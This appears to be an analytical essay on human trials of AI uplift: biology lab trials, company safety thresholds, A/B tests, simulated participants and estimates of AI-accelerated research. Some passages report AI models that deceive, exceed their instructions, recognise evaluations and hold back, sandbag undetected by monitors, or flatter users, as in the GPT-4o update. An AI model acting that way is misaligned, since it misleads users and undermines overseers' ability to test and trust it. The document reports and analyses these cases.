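The control arm's results should last longer, since a new model doesn't change how well people do without one. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about how many unaided novices would succeed. Five out of 76 did, and anyone planning a similar trial can now use that rate as a baseline. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points, which would more than triple the success rate from a baseline of 6.6%. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged into a narrower range once they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

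Even so, the baseline is imprecise, because 5 out of 76 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 15%. It will also shift slowly as more novices learn science with a chatbot before joining a trial. A team that compared a new AI arm with the 2025 control arm would recruit half as many people but lose random assignment, so any difference between the two groups of volunteers would look like an effect of AI.

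People will probably also keep misjudging their own speed as tools change. The direction of the error may change, since METR's developers overestimated their gain and the 2022 Copilot users underestimated theirs. The advice to time tasks rather than rely on self-reports applies in either case.

The reasons people fail are a mixed case. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of the others lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many had requested a wide selection that happened to include the right materials. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong ones and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked,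 so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

If the other 31 had also had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 AI users, or 32% of the AI arm, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control arm. The assumption is generous, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. A novice today would still find the manual work difficult but would avoid some of the bad advice.

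### Trials that try to keep up

Righetti draws five lessons from the trial. Long studies don't fit release schedules, so a regular series of trials should run alongside benchmarks. Skilled staff are scarcer than money. Trials with experts will be harder to run, so researchers should start piloting them now. Trials need careful interpretation, because nobody knows whether they overstate or understate the effects of AI outside the trial. Finally, companies should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited would add those months to the trial's lag.

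Righetti suggests a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. How old the newest result gets depends on the publication delay as well as the interval:

| Schedule | Age of the newest result | Growth in time horizon since its fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, seven-month lag | 7 to 13 months | 3.8 to 12 times |
| Every three months, seven-month lag | 7 to 10 months | 3.8 to 6.9 times |
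| Every six months, two-month lag | 2 to 8 months | 1.5 to 4.7 times |

A two-month lag would mean publishing about a month after the last session of an eight-week trial. Publishing that quickly does more to keep results current than running twice as many trials. It should be possible because researchers can write the analysis code beforehand, though they still need time to check for errors and consult on the risks of publication.

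Running trials every six months means accepting some risk between them. If the usual relation between benchmark scores and uplift doesn't hold for a new model, nobody will find out until the next trial. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. The proposal doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

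Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models appear. Its results would always be fairly recent, but each model would get few participants. Suppose a laboratory recruits 20 people per arm each month and a new leading model appears every two months. Each model then gets 40 people per arm, enough to detect a rise in success from 6.6% to about 30%, but not a much smaller one. Combining several models would give a more precise average, but it would be less useful if the newest model is much better than the rest. Eight weeks of sessions would also take up nearly all of the two months, so the team would have to either keep participants on an ageing model or let them switch halfway.

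Medicine has a related design, the platform trial, in which researchers add and drop treatments while sharing one control arm. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments that began in March 2020, worked this way. An AI trial that tested three models against a shared control arm, with 77 people per arm, would need 308 participants, while three separate trials would need 462. Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving recruited participants another model to use is straightforward.

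Sharing a control arm has two drawbacks. If the control arm does badly by chance, every model looks better than it is. The team can also fairly compare a model added late only with control participants who joined from then on, because earlier ones may differ in ways unrelated to AI. So in an eight-week trial, most of the participants needed for a late arm would have to be new.

Comparing two models directly, as METR's fixed-task pilot did, removes the need for people willing to work without AI, but it can't show whether either model is better than no AI, which is the comparison that matters for a question about biological weapons. The difference between two models is also usually smaller than the difference between a model and no AI. If 9.2% of novices succeeded with the older model and 13.2% with the newer one, a trial would need about 970 people per arm to detect the difference.

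Researchers can partly update an old trial without new participants by checking how newer models handle the problems on which its participants got bad advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This can show that a particular obstacle is gone. But better advice would have changed what participants did next, and the old records can't show how.

### Is talent scarcer than money?

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, and not cost. As evidence, Righetti compares the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million, with two biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million (the Virology Capabilities Test) and $2.9 million (LAB-Bench). A benchmark should still cost far less per model, because a team can rerun it on every new one. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark can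 no longer show that they do worse than experts.

The trial's history partly supports the argument. Its main weakness was its small size, but a larger budget might not have fixed that, because Hong and colleagues recruited as many people as their over-optimistic power calculation called for. A bigger pilot might have caught the mistake, and running one takes experienced staff as well as money.

Money would matter more in a repeat. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 634 people. If at least half of the $1.9 million was fixed, and the extra participants didn't need a larger laboratory, the total would be at most

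$0.95 million + $0.95 million × (634 ÷ 153) ≈ $4.9 million

A few large companies or a government could still afford that, but two such trials a year would cost nearly $10 million. Each would also need about four people for a year, as the first did, unless experience shortens the work, which Righetti expects.

Righetti has an interest in the argument, since the same post encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also advertises for scientists and operators, which shows demand but not that the jobs are hard to fill. If higher salaries would attract good operations staff from other industries, as they might, the shortage is partly one of money. Pay also seems to matter to participants, since Becker and colleagues thought that the lower rate in METR's follow-up had discouraged some developers from taking part.

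More money or staff would not shorten the eight weeks of sessions. An experienced team could shorten the preparation and the six months between the last session and the preprint. Those six months made up most of the trial's seven-month lag.

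## Human trials in safety decisions and in capabilities work

A seven-month lag matters most when a company can't decide without the result. The lag seems to be a bigger problem for safety decisions than for capabilities work, which aims to make models better at tasks. A computer can check within seconds whether a model's program passes its tests, but a company has to study people to learn whether a model would help someone build a weapon. In 2025 and 2026, however, companies usually tightened safeguards without waiting for a trial, and capabilities work also relied on human trials, though very fast ones.

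### Thresholds about help given to people

Several AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three companies use. These are the lower of their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, in shortened form:

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it | Assessment |
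|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Treated as crossed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Gemini 3 Pro judged to be below it |

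All three depend on what people could do without the model, and a randomized trial with a control arm estimates how much the model adds. OpenAI's wording specifies the control condition, but that condition is now hard to reproduce because search engines include AI answers.

Test scores don't settle the question because an attacker has to get through several stages. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of two stages that need information, and a 2% chance at each of two that need practical skill:

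chance of success = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.01%

With perfect information from a chatbot, the chance rises fourfold, but only to 0.04%. A company that looks for a doubling would conclude that its threshold had been crossed, while one that asks about severe harm might not. A trial that covered only the information stages would not show which conclusion was right.

### Anthropic's trials

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included separate models, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

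The evidence included the trial that found a 2.53-fold uplift when people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. But Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be well below it.

Under a rule like this, a company keeps safeguards on when evidence is missing, so a slow trial delays only their removal. If the company instead adds safeguards only after a trial has shown uplift, users have unrestricted access for as long as the trial takes. A trial too small to detect a doubling would leave the safeguards on under the first rule and off under the second.

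Anthropic kept running trials, with experts as well as novices. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores on written laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning sign. These ratios compare scores and don't measure how much more likely an attack is to succeed.

Anthropic published the two ratios without confidence intervals, and the samples were small. If each arm had ten people whose scores typically varied by 40% of the average, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.9, which includes 1.82 and extends well beyond 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference may be chance, or the model may have recognised the test and held back, as Anterola and colleagues suggest.

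In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, people wrote virology protocols, and graders counted critical failures. Participants averaged 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and no participant produced a complete protocol. In the second, people planned a catastrophic attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

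By then, Anthropic already assumed that its strongest models had crossed the lower threshold. The open question was whether they had crossed the upper one, which concerns help for expert teams making novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts the model below the upper threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic again combined human-run and automated tests for Mythos 5.1, released in September.

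None of these trials automatically settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which results would mean that it has. The policy calls for a convincing argument instead, so a trial is one input into a judgement.

### What other companies use

Anterola and colleagues report that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts. OpenAI had experts probe GPT-5 for dangerous abilities. It said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its threshold but treated the model as if it did. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its threshold without running an expert uplift trial.

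*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also from July 2026, describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written with a model. The paper describes balancing the groups by experience with language models but does not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

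Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only radiological plans showed a material improvement. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the problem, updated its filters, and repeated the tests, which the new version passed.

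The study's size limits what the other three results mean. In a typical domain, about 45 people planned with the model from the start and about 90 planned without it. The minimum detectable effect of this comparison is

2.8 × √(1/45 + 1/90) ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

Amazon's correction for testing many scores at once further raises the smallest improvement the trial could detect. A smaller improvement in biological plans could easily have gone unnoticed, and under Amazon's rule it would have counted as no material uplift. Amazon did take precautions when results only came close to the threshold, so the rule is less lax than it looks.

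### Decisions that tests of the model can support

Thresholds for hacking also mention attacks that people might carry out, but companies can test for them without human participants because a model can attempt the whole attack on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues describe a simulated attack with 32 steps, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for hacking after its tests. Anthropic had never set a threshold for hacking, but it limited access to Mythos Preview. Biology has no equivalent test, because a model can't complete the practical stages on a computer.

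OpenAI's next decision about a model's hacking abilities shows how quickly such evidence can lead to action, in this case by delaying capabilities work. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on August 7 that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, its highest, for an upcoming model. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that less than two weeks later, OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. On September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. This took 27 days, about half as long as the fieldwork in the largest laboratory trial with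 novices.

Companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues propose a common version, under which a model crosses the line if progress runs at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months. They measure progress with an index of benchmark scores. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index rose 16 points in 134 days:

16 ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

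43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7 times the earlier rate

This measure lags too, because the rise happened before Mythos Preview was available. A trial that timed researchers with and without the model could give an earlier indication, but it wouldn't settle the question alone. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on things like computing power.

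Decisions about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, depend even less on human participants. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. They can look for both behaviors by giving a model tasks, without recruiting participants.

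OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation for GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model.

This faster evidence can be unreliable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspected it was being evaluated and did not always say so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, but only when researchers had pushed it to evade them. A randomized trial would not help much with either problem, because it compares averages while the worry is about rare acts, and a model might also recognise the trial. Ordinary use by staff before release is probably more informative, since it puts the model in situations that no test writer invented.

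### Fast trials with live users

Most feedback during the training of recent models comes from automatic scoring, such as tests that a program must pass. Companies also pay workers to choose the better of two answers, and use the choices to train a reward model that can score millions of new answers without the workers.

When a company tunes a product, it often runs a randomized trial, usually called an A/B test. The software randomly gives some users the new version and leaves the rest on the old one, then compares how often they return or how they rate the answers. Suppose half of users normally come back the next day, and the company wants to detect a rise to 50.5%:

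n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000 people per arm

A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can enrol more people in a trial within a few hours than any laboratory could recruit, and have the result in days. Nobody refuses to join, because the control arm keeps a working product and most users don't know they are in a test.

How quickly a trial gives results depends on the question. A live comparison shows which version people prefer this week, but not whether the product makes them more productive over a year. Capabilities work also has questions that take a long time to answer, such as whether coding agents lead to more finished research. Companies release products without waiting for the answers, since customers who don't find a tool useful can stop paying for it.

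### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even about bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI said in its account of the episode, published that May, that its automatic tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. The company thought the problem came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

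The live comparison probably measured what it was designed to measure. People often like being told they are right, so a flattering model can get higher ratings. Adding a million users would have made the estimate more precise but would not have shown that anything was wrong. The training signal and the trial also shared a weakness, since both favored answers that pleased users at the time.

A month-long trial might have picked up some of the harm, for instance if people had made worse decisions on the model's advice. But OpenAI could have tested for the problem in hours, without a trial, by giving the model a series of bad plans and counting how often it praised them. Its release process had no such test at the time. The company later said it would block a release over problems of this kind even when live comparisons looked good.

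### When a company has to act first

Whether a decision has to wait for people depends on the question more than on whether it concerns safety or capabilities:

| Decision | Quick proxy | What companies do without a firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous for hacking? | Attacks on simulated networks | Pause work, restrict access |
| Could it help novices make known biological weapons? | Written tests, which leave out practical skill | Assume that it could, and add filters |
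| Could it help experts make novel ones? | None that covers every stage | Rely on judgement, backed by small trials |
| Does it deceive, or exceed its instructions? | Tests of the model, which it may recognise | Withhold or monitor it |
| Do users prefer the new version? | Live comparison | Release it, then roll back if necessary |
| Does it harm users over months? | None that is well established | Release it and watch |

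The claim that safety decisions wait on slow trials therefore fits biological weapons best, but even there, companies have waited for evidence mainly before relaxing safeguards. Adding safeguards before the evidence arrives takes preparation. METR distinguishes when a company should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing early for the stricter standard, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't required it.

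Precaution also has drawbacks, which fall mostly on people with legitimate questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might sometimes block harmless requests. The public version of its June 2026 model, Fable 5, goes further by handing requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when it detects certain topics in biology or cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5, the same model with these safeguards lifted. Anthropic split its next model the same way in September, into Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

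A good trial could show that some of these restrictions are unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the stricter safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It has instead kept them for later models, which is reasonable because a trial that cleared Opus 4 would provide little evidence about its successors. Restrictions adopted as a temporary precaution can therefore last indefinitely unless trials finish while the model they tested is still in use.

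The last row of the table has the opposite problem. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it after three months, no known quick test predicts this, and most of the harm will already have happened by the time a trial detects it. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update in days because users complained almost at once, but people growing attached to a chatbot have less reason to complain.

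## Whether AI-run research could do without human participants

If a chatbot harms people only after months of use, even a well-run trial takes months to detect the harm. Researchers might get results sooner by simulating participants with a language model, by studying AI systems that work without people, or by automating everything in a trial except the participants' own work. Simulation would save the most time, but it is least reliable for predicting how people respond to an AI's advice.

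### How researchers simulate participants

A simulated participant is a language model that answers as a person would in a study. The simplest kind is a prompted persona. Researchers tell the model that it is, for example, a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, show it the study materials and record its answer. They repeat this with hundreds of descriptions and can randomly assign the simulated people to arms, as they would real ones.

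Park and colleagues used much longer descriptions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a 2024 preprint. They collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave the model each person's transcript before asking it to answer as that person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in 2025, Binz and colleagues changed the model itself by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They named the result Centaur.

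Early results were encouraging. In the 2024 preprint *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the effects measured in people, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, the simulation would get about 68% right. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly all the experiments.

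Predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If three treatments move opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, a simulator's predictions of 4, 8 and 12 correlate perfectly with those effects. The simulator would pick the strongest treatment, but a trial planned around its predictions would be far too small.

Later tests found this problem and others. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. They turned each person's case into a prompt and had several models give a rating from 0 to 10. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects, and who was most affected, varied from model to model. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded questions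 slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers, including Centaur's, then differed notably from people's. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human answers for every new application.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers from simulated participants are weak evidence that a simulation can replace a trial. For example, if 40% of both the real and simulated control groups support a policy, this match doesn't show whether the simulated treatment group will respond like the real one.

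Simulations could still make a trial smaller without replacing it. A team could simulate each participant before the random assignment and use the prediction as METR used its developers' forecasts. If the predictions correlated at 0.5 with the real outcomes, the trial would need about 0.5² = 25% fewer people. If the simulation turns out to be useless, the trial needs as many people as before, but the comparison between the arms is still fair.

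### Simulating a novice who uses AI

Survey experiments are fairly easy to simulate because everyone in an arm sees the same text and answers with a number. In a trial of AI assistance, each participant gets a different treatment, because a novice's next question depends on what they understood of the model's last answer. A simulator has to predict what the novice leaves out, which advice they trust and when they give up. In a laboratory trial, it also has to predict how they carry out the physical work.

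The simulator also has too much knowledge. A model that plays a novice in a biology laboratory was trained on textbooks the novice hasn't read. Telling it to act ignorant doesn't solve this, because it must then predict which mistakes an ignorant person would make. A simulated novice might send the assistant a photograph of its cells on the first day, because a model can probably predict that this helps, whereas many of Active Site's participants never uploaded one.

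A simulated novice and an assistant that come from similar models may also share habits. The simulated novice may word its questions in a way that the assistant handles unusually well. It may find the assistant's mistakes plausible for the same reason the assistant made them, whereas a real novice might ignore or misread the advice.

Bean and colleagues tested medical chatbots in a trial with the public and also ran the same scenarios with simulated patients. The results with simulated patients didn't predict the real participants' failures. Simulated patients probably describe their symptoms too clearly.

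Checking a simulator against people also takes a trial, and by the time that trial ends, researchers need answers about a newer model. A simulator validated on novices who used o3 would be reliable for novices who use Fable 5.2 only if people misuse both models in the same way. Researchers could test this without running new trials by simulating finished ones, one per generation of models, and comparing the simulated results with the real ones. The results of those trials would have to be absent from the simulator's training data, as they were for the unpublished studies that Hewitt and colleagues used.

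### When people are no longer part of the work

Participants would also be unnecessary if agents did the work alone. The usual measure of uplift stops being informative then. If a researcher spends five minutes starting an agent on a project that would have taken 100 hours by hand, the speed-up is

100 hours ÷ 5 minutes = 1,200

The number would be the same whether the project was excellent or worthless. The important things are how good the result is and how fast the field advances.

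METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly, without a trial, by comparing the company with its own past. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

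Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates behind that conclusion:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
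| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The comparison has no control group, since nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, that share implies that Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. Readers can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

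The estimate also covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caveat that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers were still doing that work, so how much AI sped them up still mattered.

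### Working back to the human speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. The argument is that models improve through both better software and more training compute, so software progress must more than double to double the total if compute's contribution stays the same. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, software must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four, which means software progress must triple. If compute contributes only half as much as software, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast.

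Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better software, because they also need computing power to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a threefold pace then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates roughly four to nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so Cotra settles on about 10 times but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

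The square root has a large effect on the answer. For software progress to go 2.5 times as fast, the labour would have to grow by these factors:

| Weight of labour, with the rest on computing power | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |

The staff's estimate of a 12-fold gain doesn't settle which row is right, because developers have misjudged their own speed before. A randomized trial in which some of Anthropic's researchers work without AI could help, since a fourfold gain should be easy to tell from a twentyfold one.

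Other measures of output are less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. At many software companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet products ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. METR's assessment partly answers this objection because it tracked the models' abilities, although benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of progress. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas.

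### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could already do research alone by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers. One asked about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. The papers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as reviewers for a leading conference would.

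The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering unaided apart from a fix to the software they ran on. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

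The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Good automatic reviews could in principle be used to train better research agents, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

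Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. A better setup might have helped the agents, but a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex failed in nearly all the same ways. Twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated beforehand the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%, and nearly all wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors.

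Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Fable 5. Evidence from November suggests that judgement was still the weaker area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR in tests by Kinniment and colleagues, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because people there can choose the question and leave the engineering to agents.

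In both tests, agents did the work and people judged it. Replacing those judges with AI is also risky. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites audits in which AI reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written by AI and rewarded confident overclaiming. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference. Nobody had checked those ratings against human decisions.

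### Automating everything except the fieldwork

For questions that do need participants, AI could speed up the design, the paperwork, the scoring and the analysis. Suppose a trial takes 60 weeks, of which 8 are fieldwork, roughly like Active Site's. Even if everything else took no time at all,

largest possible speed-up = 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5

Ordinary improvements achieve much less:

| Speed-up of the other 52 weeks | Length of the trial | Overall speed-up |
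|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 34 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 5 times | 18.4 weeks | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 13.2 weeks | 4.5 times |
| Instant | 8 weeks | 7.5 times |

If six weeks of ethics review and recruitment also could not be shortened, the maximum speedup would fall to 60 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3. A trial with six months of fieldwork and the same 52 weeks of other work could become at most three times as fast.

Even so, instant preparation and analysis would make results much more current. The biology trial's results came out seven months after the middle of its fieldwork, and the best models' time horizon grew about 3.8-fold in that time. If the team had published on the last day of the sessions, the lag would have been four weeks and the growth only about 1.2-fold. Researchers could also start a trial every month and so have a new result every month. Automation would make this easier by reducing the need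 for skilled staff, but participants would still need pay, benches and supervision.

### Does AI research have to wait for people?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of waiting limits AI progress in general. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss examples such as self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Developers have to test these in real conditions to find out how they fail. That means waiting for data to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

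The reply is that most AI research needs no such feedback. A company can train a model on automatically checked tasks without involving customers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's picture with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges from a fairly isolated research laboratory. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the reply so far.

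The disagreement is partly about how much useful ability comes from tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score. If most of it depends on improving a known score, models could improve twice as fast while knowledge of their effects on people accumulates at its old pace. If the doubling time of time horizons fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, time horizons would grow 15-fold during a seven-month lag instead of 3.8-fold.

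Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for products whose quality depends on how people use them, such as medical chatbots.

### Questions that need people

Some questions are about people, so better models and simulations can suggest answers but can't confirm them:

- **Can novices do dangerous practical work with a model's help?** If agents could run a laboratory through robots, researchers could test without participants what an attacker with such equipment might achieve. They would still need novices to learn what someone working by hand could do.
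- **Does a chatbot change what people believe or do?** Even a model trained on people's past reactions can't show how they will respond once they are used to AI persuasion.
- **Do people lose skills, or fail to learn them?**
- **Do some users become dependent on a chatbot or lonelier?** A simulated user has no friends to neglect.
- **Do patients, pupils and clients end up better off?** A good answer from the AI helps only if people act on it.
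- **Do people notice when an agent they supervise makes a mistake?**

The last question matters more as agents do more of the work. Narayanan considers the remaining human decisions essential for keeping control of AI, which assumes that people make them competently. Researchers could also study the question in a fast trial. They could plant errors in a random half of an agent's reports, ask engineers to review all the reports, and count how many errors the engineers catch and how many sound reports they reject. The fieldwork might take an afternoon, but planted errors may be easier to spot than a capable model's own errors.
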